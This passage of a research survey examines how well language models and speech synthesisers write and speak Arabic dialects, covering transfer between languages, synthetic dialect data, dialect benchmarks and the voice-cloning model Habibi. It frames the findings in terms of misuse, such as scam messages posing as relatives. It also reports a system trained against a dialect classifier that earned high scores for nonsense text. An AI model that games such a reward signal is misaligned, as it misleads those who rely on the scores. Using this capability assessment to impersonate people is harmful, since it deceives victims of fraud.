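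Transfer score = (2 × tokens for the one-language model − tokens for the two-language model) ÷ tokens for the one-language model

In the standard test, the one-language model trained on 42 billion tokens. A score of 0 means that the two-language model needed 84 billion to match it, half of them in the target language, so the second language neither helped nor hurt. A score of 0.5 means that it needed only 63 billion, and a negative score means that the second language made the target language harder to learn.

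The full results form a matrix of 38 by 38 languages. *ATLAS*, a summary of the project by Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026), reports, for example, that Swedish and German help Norwegian, Indonesian helps Malay, and Hebrew helps Arabic. In the paper's smaller matrix of 30 languages, English is among the five most helpful partners for 19 of them, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. Across all pairs, how much one language helps another is almost unrelated to how much it is helped in return (a correlation of −0.11), though pairs that share both a family and a script, such as French and Spanish, tend to help each other about equally.

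Sharing a script was the strongest predictor of a good score, followed by belonging to the same language family. But the average score was negative even for pairs with the same script (−0.23, against −0.39 for pairs with different scripts), so the typical second language was a slight hindrance. The test, however, assumed a target language with a large supply of text and a model of 2 billion parameters. Scores were better in larger models and earlier in training, so a Moroccan developer who runs out of local text almost at once and starts from a much larger model is in a better position than the average suggests.

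For Arabic, a more serious limitation is that Longpre and colleagues directly measured only pairs drawn from ten languages, which did not include Arabic. They estimated the other scores from the results of fine-tuning a multilingual model on one language and testing it in another. The matrix also treats Arabic as a single language, so it has no score for transfer between Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic.

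### Does transfer cross family lines?

He, Benhaim and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They trained more than 100 models on 23 languages, sorted these into five families, and found that each family's loss depended on its own share of the training data and not on which other families made up the rest. Their formula is:

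L = (E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β) × p^(−γ)

D is the total amount of data, p is the language family's share of it, and γ determines how much the family gains from a larger share. In one test, the Romance languages stayed at 20% or 50% of the data while the mix of Germanic and Slavic languages in the rest varied. The loss on the Romance languages hardly changed.

ATLAS and the formula from He and colleagues both allow transfer between languages in the same family. When He and colleagues split their Indian languages between two groups, adding text to one group improved the other. Both studies therefore imply that Egyptian Arabic text can help with Moroccan Arabic. They conflict over unrelated languages, which only ATLAS allows to contribute.

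The evidence favours ATLAS on that point. The Romance test would have produced the same result if Germanic and Slavic text had helped equally, so it doesn't show that neither helped. The "Indic" group also included Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam, which linguists assign to a separate family, Dravidian. Some of the transfer that He and colleagues attributed to kinship may therefore have occurred between language families.

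Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption directly in *ShapleyLaw*. They trained one model on 50% Chinese, 49.5% Spanish and 0.5% Japanese, and another with the Spanish and Japanese shares swapped. The model with more Japanese was much better at Chinese. The three languages belong to different families, but Japanese and Chinese share many written words.

Longpre and colleagues also compared the formulas on language mixtures they had not used for fitting. Their ATLAS formula accounted for 82% of the variation in loss, and the family formula for 70%. Without separate weights for individual languages, the ATLAS formula accounted for only 66%, so grouping languages by family does help predict loss.

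The choice of formula makes little difference for Moroccan Arabic but could matter for Tamazight. A strict family rule that put Tamazight and Arabic in separate groups would predict no benefit from Arabic text, even though Tamazight has borrowed many Arabic words. Cao and colleagues' result suggests that such borrowings can help if both languages write them in the same script, an advantage Tamazight would lose when written in Tifinagh.

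### The cost of adding languages

Languages also compete for a model's limited capacity, an effect that researchers call the curse of multilinguality. Longpre and colleagues describe it with a second formula:

L = L∞ + A × K^φ ÷ N^α + B × K^ψ ÷ D_t^β

K is the number of languages, all with equal shares of the data, and L∞ is the loss that no amount of scaling removes. Longpre and Ebrahimi found φ to be 0.11, which means that more languages require a somewhat larger model. The other exponent, ψ, was −0.04, so each language needs slightly less text of its own as the number of languages grows. By their estimate, doubling the number of languages without loss of quality requires a model 1.18 times as large and 1.66 times as much total data. Each language then needs 83% as much text as before, and the computation required roughly doubles (1.18 × 1.66 = 1.96).

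These figures assume that every language can supply an equal share of the data, which a small dialect cannot. Other experiments disagree about how much competition between languages hurts performance. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) studies models that convert irregular spellings to standard ones, much like tidying up social media posts in dialect. For a model of fixed size, performance peaked at an average of 2.5 languages and was about 40% below that peak with twelve. More data did not prevent the decline. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), however, reports that adding languages did not harm English as long as the amount of English stayed the same. It attributes the curse of multilinguality mainly to limited model capacity and poor data. If capacity is the problem, the much larger models that leading companies now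 train should be less affected.

A developer who cares about only one variety can fine-tune an existing multilingual model. Longpre and colleagues compared this with training a new model from scratch, using models of 2 billion parameters. Fine-tuning gave better results at first, but training from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. A developer would have to train on the Moroccan collection more than 900 times over to reach even the lower figure. Fine-tuning is therefore the sensible choice for any small variety, and it is also cheaper. An individual can adapt an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify) to a dialect without waiting for a large company to build a model for it.

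### Does linguistic distance predict transfer?

Tests partly support the idea that transfer weakens as linguistic distance grows. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) examines small classifiers that read a property of a sentence from a model's internal representations. It reports that a classifier trained on one language did worse in another the more the two languages' grammars differed, with a correlation of −0.66 over 272 pairings. The Arabic classifier did no better than guessing even in Arabic, though, so the study provides little evidence about transfer from Arabic.

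The most useful measure of distance between languages also depends on the task. Blaschke and colleagues tested transfer among 263 languages. Similar grammar best predicted whether a program could label parts of speech in a new language, while overlap in three-letter sequences best predicted whether a simple program could recognise topics. *Language Distances are Practical for Equitable Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Ng, Rifandi and colleagues, 2026) used distances to choose a training language for each target language on ten tasks, of which only translation involved writing. On average, choosing the closest relative on the family tree gave translation scores 25% below those from the best possible choice, and choosing by structural features gave scores 33% below. A ranking program trained on earlier transfer results reduced the shortfall to 19%.

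Transfer between languages depends partly on which languages were in the model's pretraining data. When Blaschke and colleagues used representations from a multilingual model, topic recognition was right 68% of the time if pretraining had included both the source and target languages, 47% if it had included only the target, and 36% if only the source. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) similarly found that how close two languages were inside a model predicted transfer much better than their linguistic similarity did. The amount of a dialect in a model's training data is therefore a better basis for estimating when the model will manage that dialect than linguistic distance, which can serve as a rough guide when the amount is unknown.

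### Simulating a dialect continuum

Real dialects are hard to use as test cases because a model's training data may contain fragments of them. *Evaluating Large Language Models along Dimensions of Language Variation* (Bafna, Murray and Yarowsky, 2024) avoids this problem by inventing relatives of well-documented languages. A program changes a language's sounds, word endings and vocabulary at rates the researchers set, so they can control how far each artificial dialect is from the original.

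Bafna, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *DialUp!*, used the method to train translation models. They generated many artificial dialects of a standard language, in which Italian *con riluttanza* ("reluctantly") might become *gen riluttanza*, and fine-tuned the models on them to prepare them for real dialects without using any real dialect data. They then tested translation into English from 49 varieties, scoring it with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

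The average score rose from 9.6 to 21.1 for the Romance varieties that one model had handled badly, but only from 20.2 to 21.2 for the seven Arabic varieties. Varieties very close to the standard, such as Saudi Arabic, had little room for improvement, and the method could not help with very distant relatives, such as Samoan in the Indonesian group. Gains were also smaller for varieties that models already translated fairly well, which may partly explain the Arabic result. The experiment supports the idea that models can move along a continuum in steps, but only for reading, since all the output was in English.

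DialUp also tried the reverse, replacing dialect words with standard ones before translation. Replacing function words, such as pronouns and prepositions, helped more than replacing nouns and verbs. Function words change quickly from one dialect to the next, and they are also among the most frequent words. This makes transfer harder, because frequent tokens are especially valuable to share. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) trained a model on two copies of English with separate tokens. When the copies shared only the most common 2% of tokens, the knowledge-transfer score reached 60%, compared with 89% when they shared 64% of tokens. Two dialects may therefore share most of their vocabulary yet differ in many of the tokens that help transfer most.

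### Text made by machine

Developers who lack text in a language can use a machine to produce it. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) reports that translating high-quality English text into nine languages, for a total of 1.7 trillion tokens, substantially improved pretraining. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) extends the approach to 36 languages. For those with the fewest resources, the translated collection is more than ten times the size of the largest comparable native one. The quality of the synthetic text matters surprisingly little at first. *Scaling Low-Resource MT via Synthetic Data Generation with LLMs* (2025) reports that the languages with the noisiest synthetic text gained the most from it, while results for Macedonian and Ukrainian, which already had cleaner data, improved less and sometimes got worse.

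Translated training text is limited because it keeps the phrasing and outlook of its source. *MultiSynt/MT* reports that models trained on native text beat those trained on translations on tests of Norwegian idiom and local knowledge, in both of the country's written standards. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) found a similar problem in English, where models trained on translations from 24 languages were worse at predicting text by native writers and at telling acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. Slightly stiff prose could still work for a fraudster in a fake bank notice, but not in a message that is supposed to come from a cousin.

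Dialects pose a further difficulty because the easiest way to produce dialect text is to start from the standard language and change some words. Kyslyi, Maksymiuk and Pysmennyi (2025), in *Vuyko Mistral*, did this for Hutsul, a Ukrainian dialect of the Carpathians. They collected 9,852 sentence pairs in Hutsul and standard Ukrainian, mostly from one novel, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o generate another 52,142. Small open-weight models fine-tuned on this material wrote better Hutsul than GPT-4o, according to automatic scores and GPT-4o's own judgments, but no Hutsul speaker took part in the evaluation.

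The synthetic sentences were closer to standard Ukrainian than the real ones. In the real pairs, about 26% of the words had no direct counterpart in the other version, compared with 14% in the raw synthetic pairs. To remove errors, Kyslyi and colleagues then discarded every synthetic pair in which the figure was 10% or more, which lowered the average to 0.5%. This filter would also have rejected a typical real pair. The generated text kept the standard words for technology and politics because the novel had no words for them.

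*Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (Han, 2026) compares copies of one model fine-tuned to write five regional dialects of Korean. Some copies were trained on real examples, and others on standard sentences into which a program had inserted dialect forms from a list. Judged by similarity to sentences from real speakers, the best synthetic set achieved 72% of the improvement that real data brought. On a simpler score that counted regional markers to test whether the output matched the right region, the figure was 119%, but that score used the same list of forms as the program that made the training data.

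Han then removed a fifth of the forms from the program's list and checked whether the model still used them. The model's use of those forms increased 8% as much as it did with real data, compared with 92% when the list included them. The model had learned little of the dialect beyond the substitutions it was shown, so a developer cannot use this method to generate local words that nobody has written down.

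Real dialect text is scarce, but producing enough to train on is not necessarily expensive. In Han, training on 8,600 real examples produced text closer to real dialect than training on 26,600 synthetic ones. At one sentence a minute, a native speaker could write 8,600 sentences in about 18 working days.

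## What Arabic dialect benchmarks show about generated text

Researchers measure how well models handle Arabic dialects by giving each model the same fixed set of tasks, called a benchmark. One early example, AraDiCE (Mousi et al., 2024), mainly tested whether models' answers were accurate and culturally appropriate. Such tests provide little evidence about the misuse of generated text, because a model may understand a message in Moroccan Arabic without being able to write one.

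### Understanding a dialect and writing it

Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues (2024), in *AL-QASIDA*, tested both abilities. They gave nine models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, tasks in the dialects of Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Palestine, Sudan, Egypt, Algeria and Morocco, and scored them on four dimensions:

| Dimension | Question | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Does the model write the dialect it should? | Automatic dialect identification |
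| Understanding | Does it grasp text in the dialect? | Translation into English |
| Quality | Does it write the dialect well? | Translation from English, human ratings |
| Diglossia | Can it convert between the dialect and MSA? | Translation in both directions |

For fidelity, they multiplied the scores of two automatic classifiers:

ADI2 = ALDi × NADI

ALDi measures how dialectal a text is, from 0 for pure MSA to 1 for fully dialectal text in any dialect. NADI is the second classifier's probability that the text comes from the requested country. If a model writes a sentence with an ALDi of 0.8 and the second classifier is 90% sure that it is Moroccan, its ADI2 for Moroccan is 0.8 × 90% = 72%. For an equally dialectal sentence that would be normal in Syria, Jordan and Palestine, the classifier might give Syria a probability of only 40%. The sentence would then score 32% for Syrian, even if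 Syrians could find no fault with it. ADI2 therefore favours dialects with distinctive forms, so it is better for comparing models in one dialect than for comparing dialects.

Models from 2024 were poor at writing in Arabic dialects. When the prompt was in English and named a dialect, only GPT-4o scored above 13%, and only in half of the dialects. Scores were higher when the prompt was written in dialect, but almost all were still below 50%. Most of the failed responses were in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) rather than the wrong dialect. One of the researchers needed 14 turns to get ChatGPT to reply in Egyptian Arabic.

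Yet the same models translated from dialect into English better than from English into dialect. The automatic scores probably exaggerate this gap because they measure overlap with one human translation, and a dialect sentence has many acceptable spellings and wordings, while English spelling is standardized. Human ratings are better evidence. Two speakers of Egyptian Arabic and one of Syrian Arabic judged GPT-4o and Cohere's Command R+ on 50 prompts each. They found that the models usually wrote fluent Arabic and did what the user asked, but mostly in the wrong variety. Fluency ratings did not appear to fall as the text became more dialectal.

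In AL-QASIDA, Robinson and colleagues concluded that the models could write dialect but were "reluctant" to do so. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because Egyptian and Syrian are among the better-documented dialects and the models may have switched to dialect mainly when the sentence was easy. The conclusion is less secure for Moroccan and Sudanese, which the human judges did not rate.

### Suppressed abilities and missing ones

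If a model fails to write a dialect because it defaults to MSA, it already has the ability, and a small change may be enough to make it use the dialect. If it has never learned the dialect's words and grammar, someone has to find or produce the missing data and train the model on it.

Models may default to MSA because of post-training, the stage in which a company teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions. Pretraining data probably includes many dialects, but post-training examples are typically in MSA or in a formal tone. Robinson and colleagues found some support for this explanation in Cohere's models, which kept to the user's dialect better before post-training than after it, though partly because the versions without post-training tended to repeat the prompt. Llama 3.1 did about equally well with or without post-training, so post-training does not always have this effect.

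Models might also process every dialect as a kind of MSA, but Sallouh, Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?*, found no sign of this in five models. They gave each model sentences with the same meaning in 25 city dialects and MSA, and compared the internal representations layer by layer. If the models were converting dialect into MSA, dialect words should have looked more like their MSA equivalents than like other words of their own dialect, especially in the middle layers. The dialects' representations overlapped heavily but showed no particular tendency towards MSA, and a sentence's dialect could still be identified from them. Sallouh and colleagues suggest that the preference for MSA arises elsewhere, perhaps from the amount of MSA in the training data, its consistent spelling or the feedback that models receive in post-training.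 The models were fairly old, and the test could have missed a weak effect. Still, the result fits evidence from other languages that models often fail only at the last step, when they put a concept into words.

A few examples in the prompt can be enough to release a model's suppressed ability to write in a dialect. When Robinson and colleagues started each prompt with five sample exchanges in the right dialect, Command R+ wrote more dialect in every kind of text they tested. Five examples cannot teach a model a dialect, so they can only have indicated that the reply should be in one the model could already write.

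Sometimes a prompt only has to name a dialect for a model to write in it. In *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation*, Jon, Bondok and Bojar (2026) had models translate English sentences, mostly short phrases for travellers, into 15 dialects and MSA. When they asked GPT-4.1-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, to translate into "Arabic", the results scored 6.0 on BLEU against human translations into Egyptian. When they asked for "Egyptian Arabic", the score was 23.6. Naming the dialect also raised the Syrian score from 4.8 to 20.8 and the Moroccan score from 3.2 to 10.6. These increases show how much dialect the model could already write. The low scores don't indicate a defect, because MSA is a sensible response to a request for "Arabic".

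The Moroccan score remained less than half the Egyptian one. Varied spelling may explain part of the difference, but some of it probably reflects words and constructions that the model has not learned and that a prompt cannot supply in general.

This distinction affects estimates of when a misuse will become practical. If an ability is only suppressed, it can appear as soon as a company changes its post-training data or a user rephrases a request. A forecaster who looks only at a model's default replies may therefore think the model is years from writing a dialect that it can already write.

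### The AMIYA contest

AMIYA tested how far small research teams could improve open-weight models' performance in Arabic dialects. Robinson and colleagues reported the results in March 2026. Six teams entered 45 systems, which together covered Moroccan, Egyptian, Palestinian, Syrian and Saudi Arabic. Five teams trained only on the organisers' data, which came from 17 sources and included tweets, song lyrics and film subtitles. The sixth added 30,000 lines of captions from Turkish television series dubbed into Syrian Arabic.

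The organisers scored the systems on ADI2. Three native speakers then rated each team's main entry on 100 responses per dialect, giving up to 5 points for fluency. A score of 5 meant "indistinguishable from native Arabic text", 4 meant "understandable, but likely not native", and 3 meant clearly not native. The table below covers only the main entries. The baseline is Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, without further training.

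| Dialect | Baseline ADI2 | Highest ADI2 | Fluency of that system | Highest fluency | ADI2 of that system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moroccan | 10.2% | 70.1% | 1.43 | 3.37 | 67.9% |
| Egyptian | 11.1% | 62.9% | 2.22 | 3.59 | 44.5% |
| Palestinian | 1.9% | 12.2% | 2.40 | 3.48 | 9.5% |
| Syrian | 1.3% | 38.9% | 2.63 | 3.43 | 17.8% |
| Saudi | 0.9% | 46.4% | 2.38 | 3.37 | 10.1% |

Large gains on ADI2 can overstate progress. The system with the highest Moroccan score wrote text that the Moroccan judge found close to incomprehensible. The National University of Singapore built it by training a classifier to recognise dialects, using the classifier to label responses as good or bad, and then training the model to favour the good ones. That method rewards any text the classifier labels as Moroccan, including a string of Moroccan words that makes no sense.

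A score of 70% may be higher than ordinary human writing would get. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) reports an average ALDi of 0.61 for dialogues that native speakers translated into 13 dialects. ADI2 multiplies ALDi by a probability, so those dialogues could not average more than 61% on ADI2. People mix dialect words with standard ones, so a model that uses a dialect word wherever it can may score higher than they do.

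A system with a high ADI2 can still write well, though. The most fluent Moroccan system, from Maastricht University, scored almost as high on ADI2 as the Singapore one. The Maastricht team trained one set of adjustments to its model on plain dialect text and another on translations, then merged them. Given an English prompt about how a corporate lawyer might launch an AI company, to be answered in Moroccan Arabic, the system produced a reply that got full marks for fluency and for following the request. An average of 3.37 can therefore include some responses that could pass as a native speaker's.

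The judges rated the Arabic for fluency regardless of whether it was dialect or MSA. The system rated most fluent for Saudi dialect, from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, had an ADI2 of only 10.1%, so some of its fluency may have been in MSA. Even with fluent MSA counted, no system reached an average fluency score of 4 in any dialect.

The judges also rated how fully each response met the request, from 1 (not at all) to 3 (completely). The best average was 2.10, and most systems scored below 2. Two systems confused *sfiha*, a well-known Syrian meat pastry, with the Arabic term for a tectonic plate. Others described the Saudi flag incorrectly, though in fairly fluent Arabic.

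For translation, the organisers used chrF++, which measures how many short sequences of letters and words an output shares with a human translation. It counts sequences of one to six letters, single words and pairs of words. Precision (P) is the average share of the output's sequences that also occur in the human version, and recall (R) is the average share of the human version's sequences that occur in the output. Recall counts for more:

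chrF++ = 100 × 5PR ÷ (4P + R)

If P is 40% and R is 30%, the score is about 32. Because the measure counts matching parts of words, a different ending or a small change in spelling lowers the score less than it would with BLEU.

By this measure the gains were modest. In translation from English, the best system scored 32.3 against the baseline's 23.9 in Moroccan Arabic, but only 36.3 against 35.5 in Saudi Arabic. The Singapore system did poorly, scoring 8.6 in Moroccan Arabic.

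The Saudi results are unreliable for another reason. Many of the test sentences came from FLORES, a collection of translations whose "Saudi" text is almost identical to its MSA text, so a system translating from MSA into Saudi would score well by changing almost nothing. The baseline scored 61.4 on this task and beat every entry, including the Maastricht system, which scored 24.2 despite having the highest Saudi ADI2. The two measures reward opposite behaviour here, and neither shows which system a Saudi would find more convincing.

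Each dialect had only one human judge, so nobody could check whether another speaker would have agreed, and all three judges also co-wrote the report. Most of the models the teams named were small, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. AMIYA is good evidence of what a few researchers could do with free models and public data by early 2026, but it does not show how well the best models wrote dialect.

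### What stronger models write

Al Kautsar and colleagues included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading models of 2025, in their tests. Their benchmark, ArabCulture-Dialogue, consists of 3,471 short conversations about daily life in 13 Arab countries, each in MSA and in the local dialect. A language model drafted the MSA versions, and 26 native speakers corrected them and translated them into dialect. In the first task, the models chose the most suitable next line from three options. In the second, they translated the conversations from MSA into dialect, and GPT-5 graded the translations from 1 to 5. The last column below shows its grade for using the correct dialect.

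| Model | Right choices, MSA | Right choices, dialect | ALDi of translations | Dialect grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | 94.8% | 0.61 | 4.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.2% | 93.9% | 0.67 | 4.51 |
| Hala 9B | 77.9% | 73.3% | 0.06 | 1.06 |
| SILMA 9B | 78.3% | 71.6% | 0.39 | 1.28 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.1% | 60.9% | 0.53 | 1.31 |
| ALLaM 7B | 41.8% | 39.8% | 0.46 | 3.02 |
| Human translators | – | – | 0.61 | 4.26 |

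In the choice task, the gap between MSA and dialect is several points for most of the small models and almost zero for the two large ones. The small models' comprehension scores also predicted little about their writing. Hala, an Arabic-centred model, was the best small model at choosing replies in dialect, but its translations were almost pure MSA. ALLaM, also Arabic-centred, was barely better than guessing at the choices (33%) but wrote by far the best dialect of the group.

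GPT-5 graded its own dialect translations above professional-standard human ones. A model may grade its own phrasing too highly, and it cannot mark down errors it does not recognise. Al Kautsar and colleagues compared samples of its grades with human ratings for Moroccan, Egyptian, Lebanese and Emirati Arabic. On the fluency of GPT-5's translations into dialect, the grades differed from the human ratings by an average of between 0.04 and 0.76 of a point. For Moroccan, the average difference was 0.40, and no grade differed by more than one point. The overall Moroccan fluency grade was 4.58, so people would probably also rate GPT-5's Moroccan Arabic as fluent. The human raters checked only meaning and fluency, so the grades for correct dialect remain unconfirmed.

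A third task, in which the models had to continue a conversation in a given dialect, gave inconclusive results. GPT-5, acting as judge, scored its own dialect replies slightly higher than its MSA ones. However, an automatic language identifier recognised the requested dialect in only 45% of GPT-5's replies and 51% of Gemini's. The identifier is unreliable. It gave every reply in a Gulf dialect a score of zero, even when the text was clearly colloquial, because its labels did not match the countries in the test. It also failed to recognise 28% of GPT-5's replies in MSA.

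Open-weight models can also write good dialect if they are large enough and have seen enough of it. *Jais 2* describes an Arabic-centred model with 70 billion parameters, pretrained on more than 600 billion tokens of Arabic and then fine-tuned on material that included 17 dialects. In Jon and colleagues' study, this model and three others translated 100 English sentences into Egyptian, and a human evaluation graded the results out of 100:

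| Model | Accuracy of meaning | Correctness of dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Jais 2 70B | 94.6 | 98.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96.3 | 96.0 |
| Command R (August 2024) | 93.4 | 86.8 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 93.0 | 36.4 |

All four models conveyed the meaning, but they differed in how well they wrote the dialect, and two got it nearly right. GPT-4.1-mini's BLEU score of 23.6 for Egyptian suggested much worse writing than the manual check found. Text in other dialects may therefore also be usable despite low automatic scores, although Jon and colleagues checked only Egyptian by hand. The test used short travel phrases, which are easier than a personal message. The sentences have also been public since 2018, so the models may have seen them in training.

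Fine-tuning can't easily make a small general model good at writing dialect. When Al Kautsar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, a Chinese open-weight model, its dialect grade rose only from 1.51 to 1.56. Gemma 2 9B improved more, from 1.31 to 2.19, but remained far behind GPT-5 and ALLaM. Models like these seem to lack much of the ability to write dialect, rather than having a suppressed ability that fine-tuning could bring out.

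More recent commercial models still have trouble with local idioms. *Beyond Fluency* (Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 31 questions in Saudi dialect, mostly about what expressions mean. For example, "May God whiten your face" is a compliment or a way to say thanks, and "blue the grocery" means "dash to the shop". Native speakers wrote the questions and the scoring criteria. Kimi K3 scored 53.1%, GPT-5.6 52.6%, Gemini 3.7 50.7% and Claude Opus 5 42.7%.

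Those scores understate how well the models handle Saudi Arabic in general, because Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues rewrote or dropped any question that a model answered perfectly in a trial run. They also deducted points for errors, so a single answer could score below zero. The types of mistakes are more relevant to how well the models write. Of 466 errors, only 21 were lapses into the wrong language or variety, such as MSA or English, and GPT-5.6 made none of these. The largest category, with 174 errors, covered misleading or unclear answers, including some in the wrong register, so it may include a few more lapses into formal Arabic. Even so, these models seem to slip out of dialect far less than those of 2024 did. Their remaining weakness is understanding what people mean by local expressions, which would matter more in a long exchange than in a single message.

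None of these studies asked native speakers to tell models' writing apart from human writing. The existing ratings make it likely that the best models can already write short, fluent messages in the major dialects. For Moroccan, the evidence is grades from GPT-5 and a small sample of human grades, and it is less certain that the messages would sound local to a Moroccan.

### Does closeness to standard Arabic help?

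If closeness to a well-documented relative determined quality, models should write best in the dialects most like MSA. Jon and colleagues' results allow a rough test. When asked only for "Arabic", GPT-4.1-mini evidently wrote MSA, because its score against the human MSA translations was almost the same as when it was asked for MSA by name. We can therefore crudely measure each dialect's similarity to MSA by how closely this output matched the human translations into that dialect. The scores below use chrF, the version of chrF++ that counts only letters. The last two columns are GPT-5's dialect grades from Al Kautsar and colleagues.

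| Dialect | Similarity to MSA (chrF) | GPT-4.1-mini asked for the dialect (chrF) | ALLaM 7B, dialect grade | GPT-5, dialect grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudanese | 41.0 | 48.9 | 2.44 | 4.59 |
| Saudi | 40.3 | 47.3 | 3.35 | 4.64 |
| Yemeni | 37.4 | 46.3 | 2.39 | 3.52 |
| Syrian | 34.3 | 51.1 | 3.75 | 4.94 |
| Algerian | 32.8 | 40.1 | 2.10 | 4.72 |
| Egyptian | 32.5 | 52.2 | 4.17 | 4.87 |
| Moroccan | 27.7 | 41.2 | 2.06 | 4.73 |
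| Tunisian | 25.3 | 36.1 | 2.39 | 4.76 |

Across all 15 dialects in Jon and colleagues' study, the correlation between similarity to MSA and the score for dialect writing is about 0.43, so similarity explains less than a fifth of the variation. Most of the relationship comes from the Maghreb, whose four dialects had the four lowest scores. Among the other 11 dialects, the correlation is slightly negative (−0.15). Egyptian is no closer to MSA than Algerian by this measure, yet it had the highest score.

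The obvious difference between Egyptian and Algerian is that models probably have much more Egyptian text to learn from, since Egypt has about twice the population and by far the larger film and television industry. The Levantine dialects also did better than their similarity to MSA would predict. Syrian, Palestinian and Jordanian all scored at least 50, and they are so alike that a model can learn much of one from text in the others. Data in a dialect and in similar dialects appears to matter more than similarity to MSA, which matches the results for other languages.

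GPT-5's grades for its own writing suggest that closeness to MSA can even be a disadvantage. Its four lowest grades were for Yemeni, Emirati, Sudanese and Saudi. Jon and colleagues did not test Emirati, but the other three are the closest to MSA of the 12 dialects in both studies. This would make sense if shared words lead models to slip into MSA. Apart from the Yemeni grade, the differences are small, and the judge may be better at some dialects than others. But AMIYA's untrained baseline showed the same pattern, scoring 0.9% on ADI2 for Saudi and 10.2% for Moroccan, although ADI2 also favours Moroccan for its distinctive forms.

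Moroccan Arabic's distance from MSA seems to hold back small models much more than large ones. ALLaM's grade for Moroccan was about half its grade for Egyptian, while GPT-5's grades for the two dialects differed by only 0.14. If the judge's grades are even roughly accurate, Moroccans can no longer count on their dialect's distance from MSA to protect them from AI-written text.

Country averages can also hide groups whose dialects models handle much less well. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) notes that Egyptian datasets contain far less Sa'idi Arabic, the speech of Upper Egypt, than Cairene. A model that writes excellent "Egyptian" has probably learned Cairene, so its messages would be unconvincing if they claimed to come from a cousin in Aswan.

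## How speech synthesis and voice cloning spread to dialects

A text model can learn a dialect from anything people have written in it, but a text-to-speech model needs recordings with accurate transcripts. These are scarce for dialects because people seldom write down what they say in them. The recordings should also be free of noise, since the model learns the noise along with the words.

Most Arabic speech models have produced only Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). According to Chen and colleagues, the largest open collection for Arabic speech synthesis has under 100 hours from 11 speakers, all in MSA and much of it synthetic. Early attempts at dialects adapted XTTS, an open multilingual model that can clone voices. In *Towards Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech for Arabic Dialects* (2024), Doan, Waheed and Abdul-Mageed fine-tuned it on an existing Arabic dataset that they had reworked for synthesis,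 and reported convincing dialect speech. *LLM-to-Speech* (2026) describes a similar project for Egyptian Arabic that used synthetic training data. XTTS v2 already supported some Arabic, mainly MSA and Gulf dialects. In January 2026, Chen and colleagues judged that the few existing dialect models still fell short of the best English and Chinese ones, and released Habibi.

### How Habibi learned Arabic

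Chen and colleagues assembled 1,857 hours of Arabic speech, mostly from collections made to train speech recognisers. They discarded clips with an implausible number of written characters per second of speech, a sign of missing text or wrong subtitles. They also ran the noisiest recordings through software that separates voices from background sound. About half of the final dataset was Modern Standard Arabic, and only 4.2 hours were Sudanese Arabic.

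Some of this speech is less dialectal than its label suggests. About 8 of the 62 hours labeled "Egyptian" come from FLEURS, a collection whose Arabic part is MSA read in an Egyptian accent, according to *Zero-Shot Context-Aware ASR for Diverse Arabic Varieties* (2025).

Habibi started from F5-TTS, a model trained on about 95,000 hours of Chinese and English speech. In training, F5-TTS received recordings with a stretch removed, along with the full transcript, and had to restore the missing speech in the same voice. It starts from random noise and adjusts it in small steps towards a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is at each moment, which another program turns into sound. To clone a voice, a user supplies a sample of it as the intact part of the recording, and the model generates the new sentence as the missing part.

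Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned this model on MSA alone, reasoning that MSA has the most regular pronunciation and grammar and would therefore be a good bridge from Chinese and English to the dialects. They stopped when an automatic naturalness score peaked. More training would have made the pronunciation more accurate, but the voices would have begun to sound like the poor recordings. They then fine-tuned the model on the dialects, making a specialised model for each main dialect and a unified model for all of them. The unified model's training texts were labelled by country or region.

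Arabic spelling makes a dialect voice harder to get right because it leaves out short vowels, so the text alone doesn't show how to pronounce a word. Habibi also uses the label and the voice sample. When Chen and colleagues blanked out the sample, the word error rate (WER) of Habibi's Emirati speech rose from 4.9% to 10.7%, while that of its Moroccan speech rose only from 41.5% to 43.1%. A voice sample can therefore give the model information about how people speak in a place, as well as how one person sounds.

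### Most of the gain came from unrelated languages

Chen and colleagues trained three Saudi models on the same recordings but with different preparation, to find out what each stage contributed. Two speech recognisers then transcribed the output, a general multilingual model and one specialised in Saudi speech.

| Training before the Saudi recordings | WER, general recogniser | WER, Saudi recogniser |
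|---|---|---|
| None | 55.63% | 47.54% |
| Chinese and English | 14.69% | 10.83% |
| Chinese and English, then MSA | 13.30% | 10.20% |

Preparation reduced error by about 42 percentage points, as measured by the general recogniser. Chinese and English accounted for 97% of that, and Modern Standard Arabic for the remaining 3%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that speech synthesis can't spread to a dialect until a closely related language or dialect is well documented.

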